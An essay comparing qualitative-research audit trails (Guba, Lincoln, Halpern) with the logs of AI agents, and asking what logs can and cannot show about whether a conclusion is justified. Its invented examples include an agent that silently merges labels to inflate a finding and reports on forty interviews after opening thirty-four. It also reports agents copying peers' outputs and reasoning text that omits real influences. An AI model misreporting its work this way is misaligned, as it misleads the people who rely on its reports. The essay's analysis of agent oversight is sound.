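# Research audit trails and AI agent logs: what confirmability requires and what step-by-step records can show

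## Audit trails in research and logs of AI agents

In qualitative research, an audit trail is the set of records, such as interview notes and a working diary, that a researcher keeps so that an outsider can examine how data became findings. The education researcher Egon Guba borrowed the idea from accounting, where an auditor checks that a company's bookkeeping follows accepted methods and that documents support the totals. In *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries* (1981), Guba wanted somebody to do the same for studies based on interviews and observation.

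An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. The software around the model can record each step's inputs, tool calls and results in an agent log. This log resembles an audit trail, but keeping it takes no discipline because the software does it automatically. People now ask agents for market scans and scientific reports, and the person who receives the conclusion has not watched the work. If the log records every step, does it show that the conclusion is justified?

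The word "audit" has a second sense in computing, which makes it too easy to assume that an agent log can serve as a research audit trail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit log as "a chronological record of system activities", which includes who accessed a system and what operations ran in a given period. The definition does not cover whether anyone reasoned well. An agent log is roughly this kind of record, and the hope is that it can also do what Guba's audit trail does.

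### Studies that readers cannot rerun

Guba was writing about naturalistic inquiry, a broad approach to research that studies people in their ordinary settings, usually by qualitative methods. For example, a researcher might spend a year in a school to learn how teachers treat new pupils. The researcher, rather than a questionnaire, is the instrument, so the data depend on who is observing, and the observations change as the researcher tires or learns what matters. The design changes too, because the researcher uses an interview in March to decide whom to talk to in April. Guba wrote that such a design is "never complete until the inquiry is arbitrarily terminated". A sceptic can't repeat the school study like a laboratory experiment, since a second researcher would observe a different year and would be a different instrument. The nearest thing to replication on Guba's list was to split the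 research team in two during the study, give each half part of the sources, and have the halves compare notes at milestones, perhaps daily. Later readers have only the report and whatever records the researcher kept.

Guba proposed four criteria suited to judging such a study, each addressing a concern that applies to any research. He and Yvonna Lincoln later developed these criteria in their book *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985).

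| Criterion | What a reader wants to know | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Do the people whom the study describes find its account believable? | Internal validity |
| Transferability | Is the setting similar enough to another one for the findings to hold there? | External validity |
| Dependability | Can an outsider verify that the research process was sound professional practice? | Reliability |
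| Confirmability | Can an outsider verify that the findings are grounded in the data and reasonably interpreted from them? | Objectivity |

Records alone do little to establish credibility. The main test of credibility is to take the findings back to the people who supplied the data, which Guba considered the most important single thing a researcher can do. Transferability depends on a full description of the setting, which lets a reader compare it with another. Audits are used to assess dependability and confirmability.

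Dependability requires that a reader be able to attribute a change in the data to its source, whether that was a mistake, a change in the school or the researcher's improved observation. Guba called this "trackable variance" and did not require identical results every time, because researchers change as they work, sometimes for the better. Confirmability replaces the demand for an unbiased researcher. Guba doubted that method could screen out a researcher's predispositions, since they shape the choice of method. Following the philosopher Michael Scriven, Guba moved the burden from the investigator to the data. Whether somebody else can confirm the investigator's interpretation of the data matters more than whether the investigator is neutral.

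Guba acknowledged that a naturalistic researcher who takes every recommended step only makes it more probable that the study is trustworthy, and can persuade a critic but not compel one to agree. Conventional researchers could treat randomisation and control as a complete defence, at least on their own assumptions. It would be unfair to hold agent logs to a stricter standard than naturalistic research, because a log can be useful to an auditor without proving a conclusion.

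### An agent run, step by step

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The execution is a loop. For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

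The run begins with instructions, and the user's request is the smallest part of them. The software first adds a list of the tools the model may call, rules about which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of its working folder. OpenAI's server can also add a system message, which the program on the user's machine does not control. An auditor who has only the user's request therefore lacks the rest of the instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that instructions can come from several parties in this way, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw may take some work.

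The model then produces reasoning text (also called chain of thought), which it writes before it acts or answers, and a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. The model cannot run the command itself, so the surrounding software (the "scaffold" or "harness") reads the call, carries it out and returns the result. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that software can log and replay a call in this fixed format, and match it to the exact version of the tool that ran, more easily than it could with free text.

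Next the software adds the contents of the README to the history, under the same identifier as the call so that a later reader can match the two, and sends the whole history back to the model. The model reads the result, writes more reasoning text and makes another call, perhaps to edit the file. Error messages are returned in the same way as successful results. A run can take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

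The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost. In Bolin's example, the agent ends by telling the user, "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." This last message is the self-report, the agent's closing account of what it did and found. Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle. In that version, the software ends the record with an entry containing the final text, token usage, cost and a session identifier.

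A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a run with hundreds of tool calls may exceed that limit. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The model works from this list from then on, so anyone who wants to know what it had in front of it at step 300 of such a run needs the list, even if they have a perfect record of steps 1 to 299.

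### What the model writes and what the software records

The model writes the reasoning text, the wording of each tool call and the closing message. The software records that a call ran and what it returned. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a raw record of a run as also containing timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states. Engineers use "trace", "trajectory" and "transcript" more or less interchangeably for the complete record, including the parts the model wrote.

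The two kinds of material are not always easy to separate. If an agent writes "all tests passed" into a notes file and opens the file an hour later, the sentence appears in the log as the result of a tool call, in the part that the software recorded. This is strong evidence that the file contained the sentence, but no evidence that the tests passed. To check that, an auditor would have to find the call that ran them.

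An agent's log may contain only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. In Bolin's sample record, the software stores a readable summary next to an encrypted block. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is also a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Even the full text would not be a recording of how the model reached its answer, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on something it never mentions. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class reasoning text as model output, not as an observation of the underlying computation.

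### Stated plan, executed log and self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records from a coding agent session. The *stated plan* is the agent's written account of what it will do, such as read the configuration, update some code and then run the tests. It may be ordinary prose or, where the scaffold offers one, a task list. The *executed log* is the sequence of tool calls the agent made, each with its target. The *self-report* is the agent's final message to the user.

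Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the plan and the self-report "narration" because the agent writes both. The scaffold records the executed log as the calls are made, so an outsider can check the plan and the self-report against a record the agent did not write. A mismatch shows an auditor where to look, but it is not necessarily a fault. An agent that drops its plan after reading the code may be acting sensibly, and a three-sentence report of two hundred actions has to leave most of them out.

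Human researchers' accounts of their own work have the same problem. Guba took from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan a distinction between "reconstructed logic", the account researchers give of how they worked, and "logic-in-use", how they actually worked. Reconstructed logic is at best an afterthought about what the researcher believes happened. The methods chapter of a thesis is reconstructed logic, and so is an agent's closing message. An executed log comes much closer to logic-in-use than a methods chapter, but it records only actions. It shows that the agent opened one file and then another, but not why the agent took the second file to settle the matter.

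The log is also distinct from the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer "Your flight has been booked." The customer has a seat only if the airline's database contains a reservation. The guide calls the presence or absence of that reservation the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript. A careful auditor of that run would read the log to see what the agent tried, then check the database for the reservation.

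### Traceable and justified

Confirmability requires both traceability and justification. An output is *traceable* if someone can follow its path back through recorded steps. A conclusion is *justified* if the data support it on a reasonable reading and plausible alternatives have been considered. *Trustworthiness*, Del Siegle's teaching page at the University of Connecticut, calls for a trail that lets an auditor determine whether conclusions "can be traced to their sources" and, separately, whether the inquiry supports them.

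An output can have the first property without the second, as in this invented case. A company gives an agent forty interviews with customers who cancelled their subscriptions and asks why people leave. The agent searches the transcripts for the word "price", gets passages from fourteen interviews, reads those passages and reports that price is the main reason customers leave, with a reference to each of the fourteen. The log is complete, so the conclusion is fully traceable. Anyone can go from the sentence in the report to the passages, then to the search, and then to the company's question.

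It is also wrong. In nine of the fourteen passages, the customer says that the price was fair. In the twenty-six interviews that the agent never opened, most people complain that nobody answered their support requests. The log would help an auditor catch part of this, since it shows one search for one word and no attempt at another explanation. But the auditor would have to read the passages to learn that nine of them describe the price as fair, and open the remaining interviews to learn about the support requests.

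No improvement in logging would have changed this, because the software does not detect whether a document supports a claim. Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's record by how each came to exist. The software directly records that a step used or generated a document. A link showing that a document supports a claim comes either from a later judgment by a person or another model, or from the agent's own assertion. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's assertion as the weakest of these, since a generated citation need not support the sentence it is attached to. The fourteen references in the report are assertions of this kind. The fourteen passages did lead the agent to its answer, but a search result can influence a conclusion without justifying it.

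A conclusion can also be sound but impossible to confirm. Suppose the agent had read all forty interviews, weighed price against poor support and blamed the support, and the company had then deleted the log and the transcripts. The conclusion would be just as sound, but no outsider could confirm it.

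## What Lincoln and Guba's texts require of a confirmable study

Over about four years, Lincoln and Guba worked out which records a researcher has to keep for an outsider to confirm a study, and what the outsider should do with them. Guba's 1981 article introduced the audit in a few paragraphs. Lincoln and Guba turned it into a procedure in a conference paper, *Establishing Dependability and Confirmability in Naturalistic Inquiry Through an Audit* (1982). In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), they adopted a fuller list of records from Halpern's 1983 doctoral dissertation.

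### Two tasks for one auditor

Guba illustrated the accounting analogy with an auditor from Price Waterhouse who examines General Electric's books. The auditor checks the bookkeeping method for "creative accounting" and then certifies the bottom line. Guba compared the documents behind the entries to a study's data, and adding up the entries to interpreting the data.

Checking the method corresponds to a dependability audit. In the school study from the previous section, the auditor would read how the researcher chose whom to interview and why the plan changed in April, then comment on whether these decisions fall within accepted practice. Checking the bottom line corresponds to a confirmability audit. If the researcher concluded that teachers judge new pupils by their older siblings, the auditor would look for the interviews and observations behind that conclusion and check whether they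 support it. Guba described the dependability audit as mainly concerned with a study's process and the confirmability audit with its products. The same person can do both, as usually happens in accounting.

"Product" here means the findings and interpretations. The word later caused some confusion, because Lincoln and Guba (1988), in *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, used it for the written case study. They proposed separate criteria for judging the case study, such as clarity and craftsmanship, and described all four of the older criteria as judgments of process. Under either usage, good writing does not make a study more confirmable.

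The accounting analogy is weakest when the auditor checks interpretations, because a year of notes on a school has no single correct interpretation in the way that a column of figures has a single correct total. Lincoln and Guba therefore made reasonableness the standard, not replication. The auditor judges whether a careful person could draw the study's interpretation from its data, even if the auditor would have drawn a different one. In 1988 Lincoln and Guba said that a man and a woman studying the same setting at the same time might present it very differently, and that readers should honour both accounts.

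Other methodologists have asked for more. Carcary (2009), in *The Research Audit Trial*, quotes Sandelowski's definition, which calls a study auditable when another researcher can follow its decisions and could reach "the same or comparable but not contradictory conclusions". This is still much weaker than replication, because Sandelowski assumes the second researcher has the first one's data, perspective and situation.

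Reasonableness is a vague standard, as Guba acknowledged. He distinguished a criterion from a decision rule. Researchers can require a dependability audit without knowing what makes one adequate, and require evidence from several sources without knowing how many are enough. Guba compared this to asking whether a 46 per cent return rate is adequate for a questionnaire, and thought researchers would learn what was adequate only by applying the criteria.

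### What the researcher has to keep

Halpern's scheme sorts the records in an audit trail, such as interview notes and a journal, into six categories. The middle column gives examples from Siegle's teaching page at the University of Connecticut, and the right-hand column applies each category to the invented school study.

| Halpern's category | Examples | In the school study |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, field notes, documents, survey results | Notes of a teacher's interview in March |
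| Data reduction and analysis products | Write-ups, condensed notes, working hypotheses, hunches | A one-page summary of the interview, with a hunch that siblings matter |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | Themes, findings, conclusions, the final report | The theme "family reputation" |
| Process notes | Notes on method, on trustworthiness and on the audit trail itself | A note on why the researcher began to interview older pupils in April |
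| Material on intentions and dispositions | The proposal, personal notes, expectations | A prediction in September that teachers would sort pupils by test scores |
| Instrument development information | Pilot forms, preliminary schedules, observation formats | The first draft of the interview questions |

Keeping the summaries and hunches after the report is written can help an auditor find where a claim departed from the data. Suppose the report says that teachers distrust the younger brothers of difficult pupils, but in the March interview the teacher said only that she "knew the family". An auditor with only the interview and the report could see that they differ, but not where the difference arose. The one-page summary would show this, because the researcher first wrote "distrusts" there. The auditor could then check whether the researcher had made the same leap in summarising other interviews.

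This works only if someone can get from the report to the right summary and from the summary to the right interview. Cutcliffe and McKenna (2004), in *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails*, quote the 1985 book's remark that an auditor can easily settle whether findings rest on the data "if appropriate audit trail linkages have been established". Without those linkages, even a complete set of raw data, such as a cupboard full of unlabelled tapes, would be close to useless to an auditor.

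Halpern meant the scheme to apply to every form of inquiry. As Cutcliffe and McKenna point out, Lincoln and Guba added that some of the six categories may not be appropriate for a qualitative study. For example, a researcher who only watches and talks to people may have few forms or surveys to put in the last category.

The records also have to cover choices that the data don't show. Naturalistic researchers do not usually sample at random, so a reader needs to know how one interview led to the next. Guba gave the example of asking each person to nominate someone whose point of view is as different as possible from their own. An auditor who finds this rule in the process notes, and a list of nominations that matches it, has some reason to believe that the researcher was looking for disagreement. The interviews alone would not show this, since the researcher could have found the same people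 through one friendly teacher's introductions.

When researchers took findings back to the people they had studied, Guba wanted similar documentation to show that they had done so and how the study changed as a result. If the teachers objected to "distrust" and the researcher kept the word, an auditor would want to know why.

Guba also recommended setting aside material such as videotapes of lessons, which he called "referential adequacy materials". If the researcher later claims that teachers behave in a certain way, someone else can test the claim against the tapes. Guba suggested that a panel of experts could do this. The panel could then check the claim without relying on the researcher's notes, though it would still depend on the researcher's choice of which lessons to film.

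### The reflexive journal

The remaining records concern the researcher. A reflexive journal is a dated record of the researcher's expectations, reactions, decisions and reasons, which others can use to trace bias. Guba called a continuing journal with daily introspections "indispensable" to reflexivity, which for him meant revealing the assumptions that led researchers to frame their questions and present their findings as they did. He cited the sociologist Shulamit Reinharz, who complained that research reports typically discuss the problem and the method but leave out the researcher. Reinharz wanted researchers to document how their own orientation changed during the work.

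Guba gave an example of what an auditor could learn from such a journal. If a researcher has spent six months at a site and still describes the local people exactly as in the first week, the researcher has probably learned nothing from being there. The final report might not show this, since a researcher can present a first impression as a discovery.

Guba and Lincoln later turned this into a check called progressive subjectivity, in which researchers archive their changing expectations as the study goes on. An online textbook from EdTech Books quotes their 1989 warning that credibility suffers when inquirers find only what they initially expected, or get stuck on an interpretation along the way. This can't be a strict rule, because people sometimes guess right. In the school study, the researcher made a prediction about test scores but ended up with a finding about siblings, which is mildly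 reassuring. If the researcher had predicted the sibling effect in September and reported it in June, the auditor would have reason to look harder for evidence against it.

The check works only if the September prediction was written in September. A researcher who writes down "initial" expectations in June will remember them in light of what has happened since, perhaps without meaning to. The 1982 paper therefore called for bound books, dated and initialled, and for the researcher to leave a statement of early expectations with an outsider. It is hard to remove a page from a bound book without leaving a trace, and the researcher cannot quietly revise a statement that someone else holds. Software engineers now use cryptography for the same purpose. Neither method guards against entries that were untrue when written.

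A study can be confirmable even if the researcher's journal is full of prejudices. Lincoln and Guba wrote in 1988 that the early criteria let researchers claim "freedom from untrackable bias", which rules out only bias that can't be tracked. If the school researcher dislikes the headteacher and records this in the journal, an auditor can read the passages about the headteacher with that in mind and see whether the evidence holds up.

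In a summary table in his 1981 article, Guba gave "investigator-free" findings as the result of the steps towards confirmability. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, where he denies that any method can screen out a researcher's predispositions. By 1988, Lincoln and Guba's position was more consistent. They held that objectivity is neither achievable nor the aim, and that a case study should openly take account of the values behind the choice of problem, theory and general approach. They also wanted part of the report to reflect on the researcher's experience of the fieldwork, so that ordinary readers would see some of what an auditor sees in the journal.

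### What the auditor does

The auditor has to be an outsider, and Guba also requires the auditor to be competent to examine the trail and judge the procedures against accepted practice. A layperson could trace a claim to an interview but might not notice that the interviewer had asked leading questions.

It is less clear when the auditor should start. In their 1985 book, Lincoln and Guba saw some advantage in waiting until the study was almost complete, since an auditor who joins early may be co-opted, though Cutcliffe and McKenna note that Halpern's procedure had a "pre-entry" stage. An auditor who has attended a year of team meetings may have come to share the team's view of the school, but one who arrives at the end is too late to ask the team to keep any records that are missing.

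Once the auditor and the researcher have agreed on terms, the auditor gets to know the study, including its design, focus and conclusions. The 1982 paper divided the whole audit into eight steps and gave the confirmability auditor four things to check: units, categories, triangulation, and whether the conclusions can be documented.

A unit is one piece of the researcher's divided notes, such as a single remark by a teacher. An auditor can compare a sample of units with the original notes to see whether the remarks are there and whether they meant the same thing in context. A category groups units under a label. If the researcher has filed "I knew the family" under "distrust of siblings", the unit is genuine but the category is doubtful. The 1985 book likewise told auditors to consider whether category labels are appropriate when judging whether inferences from the data are logical. The company's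 agent in the previous section would have failed this check because it blamed cancellations on price, although nine of its fourteen passages about price described the price as fair.

The auditor checks that a conclusion can be documented by tracing it back through the categories and units to the data. Triangulation means comparing different sources, methods or investigators. Guba wanted researchers to document every claim from at least two sources and to rule out alternative possibilities and negative instances. Having two sources is not enough to rule these out. Two teachers who heard the same story in the staff room count as two sources, but their agreement is weak evidence about the pupils. An interview together with an observed lesson would be better evidence.

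The 1985 book also told the auditor to assess "the degree and incidence of inquirer bias", which the auditor can do by comparing the journal with the rest of the trail. For example, the auditor might take an expectation from the September entries, find the conclusions that agree with it, and check whether the researcher accepted weaker evidence for those conclusions than for the others.

Step 7 of the 1982 procedure deals with unwarranted conclusions, which researchers can draw even from good data and sound methods. Suppose the school researcher has accurate transcripts, sensible categories and two independent sources for every statement. Teachers say they expect trouble from the younger siblings of difficult pupils. In the observed lessons they reprimand those children more often, and the children's marks are lower than average. The researcher concludes that the teachers' expectations are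 holding the children back.

That may be true, but the data do not establish it. The children share a home with their older siblings, and whatever made school hard for the first child may make it hard for the second. The teachers might also be reacting to behaviour they have actually seen. An auditor could trace every statement about expectations, reprimands and marks to its source and still miss the fault, which is that by writing "holding" the researcher has claimed a cause that no interview or lesson note in the file separates from the alternatives.

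More documentation of the same kind would not help. The auditor has to consider what else could have produced these data and check the file for relevant evidence, such as the case of a younger sibling whose teacher had never met the older one. If there is none, the study is like a set of accounts in which every invoice is genuine and the bookkeeping method is acceptable, but the total is wrong. The researcher can still report what teachers expect and how they behave, but should drop the claim that this affects marks.

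Critics have since objected that two people can reason logically from the same data and reach different conclusions. An auditor who applies the standard of reasonableness therefore cannot fail a study just because they prefer another reading. In the sibling case, the auditor has a stronger complaint, because the researcher stated as a finding something the data leave open.

### What an audit leaves open

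Lincoln and Guba conceded several limits, including that the auditor works with second-hand data. The researcher sat in the classroom, and the auditor reads what the researcher wrote about it. If the researcher misheard a remark, the audit trail contains the same mistake, and if nobody wrote a remark down, the auditor can't recover it. Recordings reduce this problem where researchers have them, though they are more obtrusive, as Siegle's page notes of videotape.

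The researcher may also rely on tacit judgment that the auditor lacks. Guba adopted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can put into words, and thought naturalistic researchers should use such knowledge. After a year in the school, a researcher may correctly sense that a teacher's joke was hostile, while an auditor reading the transcript would see only a joke. Guba thought that competent investigators put their tacit knowledge into words as quickly as they can, which would let the auditor examine some of it. A note made that evening about the teacher's tone and the pupils' reactions gives the auditor much more to assess than "It felt hostile" written months later.

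An audit also has no bearing on credibility or transferability. The auditor might approve an account of the school that the teachers would reject. Siegle's page at the University of Connecticut states that a study cannot be credible unless it is dependable, which does not imply that a dependable study is credible.

For this reason Guba never proposed the audit as a sufficient test. He found it "inconceivable" that anyone would be persuaded by a study with no triangulation and no checks with the people it described. His suggested minimum for a trustworthy study included both, along with a full description of the setting, an audit trail and reflexivity. Even meeting this minimum would make a study plausible without proving its findings.

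### The seven requirements

The following list summarizes what these texts require of a confirmable study. Lincoln and Guba did not present their requirements in this form.

1. Complete raw data. The researcher keeps the original notes, recordings and documents, including those that the report does not use, since the evidence against a finding may be among them.
2. Links from claims to data. An outsider can get from any conclusion to the material behind it, through the summaries and categories in between.
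3. Decisions with reasons. The records explain why the researcher chose these people, methods and interpretations, and why the plan changed.
4. The inquirer's prior views and how they changed. The researcher writes down expectations before the findings come in, and continues to record reactions and changes of mind.
5. Protection from alteration. An outsider can tell that the researcher has not rewritten the records to fit the result.
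6. A competent outside auditor. Somebody who did not do the study, and who understands the methods well enough to criticise them, actually examines the records.
7. Conclusions that follow from the data. The data support each conclusion on a reasonable reading, and the researcher has considered the plausible alternatives. A study can meet the other six requirements and still fail this one, as the school study did when its author claimed to know why the younger siblings had low marks.

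## The research audit trail and the agent log compared record by record

In their 1982 paper, Lincoln and Guba asked the researcher to keep six kinds of record: raw data, activities, decisions about method, analysis, a reflexive diary and contacts with other professionals. Halpern's later scheme includes much of the same material. The older list is more useful for comparison with agent logs because it separates what the researcher did from what the researcher decided and believed. Agent logs record actions much better than they record decisions or beliefs.

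In this constructed example, a software company gives an agent the transcripts of interviews with forty customers who cancelled and asks for the main reason each one left. The company mentions in its request that it suspects its prices are too high. The agent opens the transcripts one at a time and writes a label for each customer into a file. It then reports that 22 of the 40 customers left over price.

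The log shows that the agent opened only 34 of the transcripts. It also shows that the file listed 13 customers under "price" and 9 under "poor value" before the agent changed all nine to "price" in a single edit. Neither the reasoning text nor the report explains the edit. An auditor reads the nine transcripts and thinks "poor value" was the better label. One customer, for example, would have paid the price if the export function had worked.

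| Record | What an agent log usually holds | What it could hold by design | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The text that each tool returned | A fixed copy of every source, opened or not | Impressions from being at the interview |
| Activities | Every tool call, in order, with its time | Linked records from all the agents and services involved | Very little |
| Method decisions | The actions that carried them out | The options, the rule chosen and the reason | Preferences that come from training |
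| Analysis | Labels and notes that the agent wrote down | A separate answer for each transcript, and every version of the labels | Whatever the model worked out without writing it down |
| Reflexive diary | The instructions, but rarely any expectations | A dated prediction before the first transcript | Views that change over months of fieldwork |
| Professional contacts | Messages from users and other agents | Reviews by other models or by people | A colleague's different experience, unless a person takes part |

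### Raw data and activities

An agent log can be a better source of raw data than a field notebook. The auditor of a field study never sees what the researcher saw. But when an agent works from documents and its log keeps full tool results, the auditor can read the exact text the model received and see, for example, whether a tool cut off a long transcript after ten pages.

The log doesn't include material the agent never opened. The six unopened transcripts may contain the best evidence against the finding, and the auditor has to get them from the company. This is easy if nobody has changed the folder, but an agent may also have relied on a web page that its owner has since rewritten. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes a specification for the records needed to work out which step caused an agent's decision. One requirement is that the software save any outside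 information a tool read and when it was read.

The agent log is strongest on activities. A human researcher writes up the day in the evening and leaves out what seemed unimportant, while the software records each call as it happens, including the ones that failed or led nowhere. In the customer example, the log shows the order in which the agent opened the 34 transcripts and the time of the edit. If the edit came after the last transcript, the file already contained the totals, and the auditor has some reason to suspect the agent changed the labels to get a simpler headline. If the agent still had several transcripts to open, it may just have been tidying up its categories.

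The record of activities still does not show what the model used. The agent opened 34 transcripts, but perhaps only a few passages affected its answer. Wang and colleagues add a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from a document to a claim and nobody has recorded whether the document supports it. This link means only that the document may have contributed to the claim.

### Decisions and analysis

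A log records the changes that result from decisions about method, but it does not usually mark them as decisions. The change from "poor value" to "price" appears as one file edit among dozens. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) measured how many such decisions go unreported in statistical work. Their software extracts each decision from an analysis's code and looks for a matching statement in the written report. They ran it on 204 analyses by agents and 19 by human teams. All of the analyses used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

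The analyses contained 3,946 decisions, or about 18 each. Between 7 and 9 per cent were "silent", meaning the code carried them out but the report never stated them. The software could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the agents' code and 53 per cent of those in the human teams' code from the reports' prose alone. Presumably the reports described many of the others too vaguely to identify. The agents' reports were therefore somewhat more complete than the human teams' reports, although 19 human analyses is a small sample.

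Balaji and colleagues could count decisions because code states them explicitly. When a model reads an interview and answers "price", no line of code contains its rule for what counts as price. The auditor in the customer example can find the merge only because the agent kept its labels in a file. If the agent had read all 34 transcripts and then written "22 customers left over price" without first recording labels, the log would contain the transcripts and the total but no analysis.

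Software can keep a fuller record of a model's work. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet tool that sends a language model one piece of text at a time, such as a transcript, and stores the text and the answer in the same row, along with a record of the prompt. The researcher can ask the model to include supporting quotations in its answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees one transcript at a time is less able to notice patterns across transcripts.

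*Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026), a user study of a similar tool, found that people trusted the tool to extract passages but worried that its labels could be inconsistent or change with the wording of a prompt. It recommends line references for every label, saved prompts, space for memos, and a codebook (the list of labels and their definitions) that users can lock. If the codebook had been locked, the agent could not have dropped "poor value" unless someone had unlocked the codebook first.

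Decisions could also have their own record. Before analysing anything, ForkSCOPE prompts the user with questions about method and labels each answer "decided", "defaulted" or "unknown". Without the "defaulted" label, an auditor couldn't tell a deliberate choice from a setting nobody thought about.

Some preferences would never appear on such a list. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. Some agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others on Claude Opus 4.6, and each model consistently favoured particular measures. Gao and Xiao found these preferences by comparing many runs, because a single log would have shown only an agent using a reasonable measure.

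### The diary and the colleagues

Agent logs are weakest as a substitute for the reflexive diary. They usually don't record what the agent expected to find before it opened the first transcript. The software could prompt the agent to state this, and a timestamp would date the statement at least as well as a bound diary does. But the statement may not describe anything that affects the model's later choices, and there is evidence that written reasoning can leave out what did affect them.

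The log does contain the instructions, which are part of the agent's starting point. An auditor can read there that the company suspected its prices were too high. In a human study, a supervisor might mention such a suspicion over lunch without anyone writing it down.

Human researchers don't always keep a formal reflexive journal either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI assistants do, applies Lincoln and Guba's four criteria. The researchers kept earlier versions of their codebook and their coding files as an audit trail, but no formal journal. They relied on joint coding, independent re-coding and review by co-authors, and had a researcher from outside the analysis audit a sample of the findings. An agent log should not be judged worse than human records merely because it lacks a journal, though these researchers did have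 other people to challenge their interpretations.

Lincoln and Guba's last kind of record covers professional contacts. An agent working alone has no colleagues to record. When several agents work together, the software can log every message between them word for word, whereas researchers' informal conversations are rarely recorded that way.

Contact with other agents may not help an agent in the way that contact with colleagues is supposed to help a researcher. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, each agent first worked alone, then revised its analysis after written reviews by AI reviewers, and revised it again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The reviews hardly changed the spread of the agents' estimates. Seeing the five reports brought the estimates much closer together, which Gao and Xiao attribute largely to imitation. In trial runs when agents were not isolated from each other, agents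 found and copied other agents' outputs.

An auditor who had only the final estimates might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. With the logs, the auditor would see that the agents converged after reading the same five reports. This is a good reason to record contacts between agents, even if the contacts did little to improve the analysis.

### What the auditor can say about the 22 customers

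If the log covers every tool the agent could have used to read the transcripts, it proves that the agent did not open six of them, so the agent had no basis for a statement about forty customers. Correcting both the coverage and the labels changes the result from 22 out of 40 (55 per cent) to 13 out of 34 (38 per cent). The two corrections have different effects, so they are worth making separately.

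| | "Price" includes "poor value" | "Price" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customers counted | 22 | 13 |
| Share of the 40 interviewed | 55% | 33% |
| Share of the 34 opened | 65% | 38% |
| Possible share of all 40 after reading the other six | 55–70% | 33–48% |

Dividing by 40 counts all six unread customers as having left for some reason other than price, which makes price look less important. The merge makes price look more important, so the two errors partly cancel out in the agent's figure of 55 per cent.

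The last row of the table assumes that anywhere from none to all of the six blamed price. Whatever the other six transcripts contain, most of the forty customers left over price if "price" includes "poor value", and most did not if it doesn't. The log proves the coverage fault, but the answer to the company's main question, whether most customers leave over price, depends entirely on the merge.

The log is less useful here, though it still helps a good deal. The auditor can use it to trace the number to one edit and nine transcripts without labeling all 34 again, but it cannot show whether the merge was reasonable. A customer who thinks a product is poor value might have stayed at a lower price, so a company considering a discount would want to count that customer. But the customer who wanted a working export function was asking for a repair, and a discount may be the wrong remedy.

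The auditor prefers "poor value" for all nine, but a competent colleague might not, so under the standard of reasonableness that preference alone is not a reason to fail the study. The auditor can still object that the report never told the company about the merge. Balaji and colleagues' rule for their own software is a sensible one: keep labels apart when in doubt, because someone can always merge them later, whereas "an incorrect merge fabricates consensus". Under that rule, the agent would have reported 13 customers for price and 9 for poor value, and left the company to decide whether to add them up.

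### Reruns in place of introspection

An auditor can rerun an agent from an earlier point and change the conditions, whereas the school researcher who disliked the headteacher cannot repeat the year without that prejudice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the exact state from which the agent made a choice, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages. The tool restarts the agent from that state many times, each time letting it choose again and continue to the end. The auditor then compares the spread of outcomes with the original run. The tool can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or switch to another model.

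In the customer example, the auditor could restart the agent just before the edit. If it merges the two labels in 45 of 50 reruns, the merge reflects a stable tendency. The auditor then deletes the company's remark about high prices from the instructions and runs the agent another 50 times from the same point. If it now merges the labels only 10 times, the remark made the merge more likely. A diary would have revealed this only if its author had noticed the influence and been willing to write it down.

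Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran an experiment of this type with whole analyses. Agents based on four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in 4,946 runs. The five versions of the instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. Between these two extremes, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference, so the company's remark about its prices might have had little effect.

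A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected about a third, including more than half of those given the strongest encouragement. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. An auditor who examined any one of the remaining analyses could have found it methodologically sound without knowing that the instructions had influenced the result. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis disclose the exact prompts, as they would code and data.

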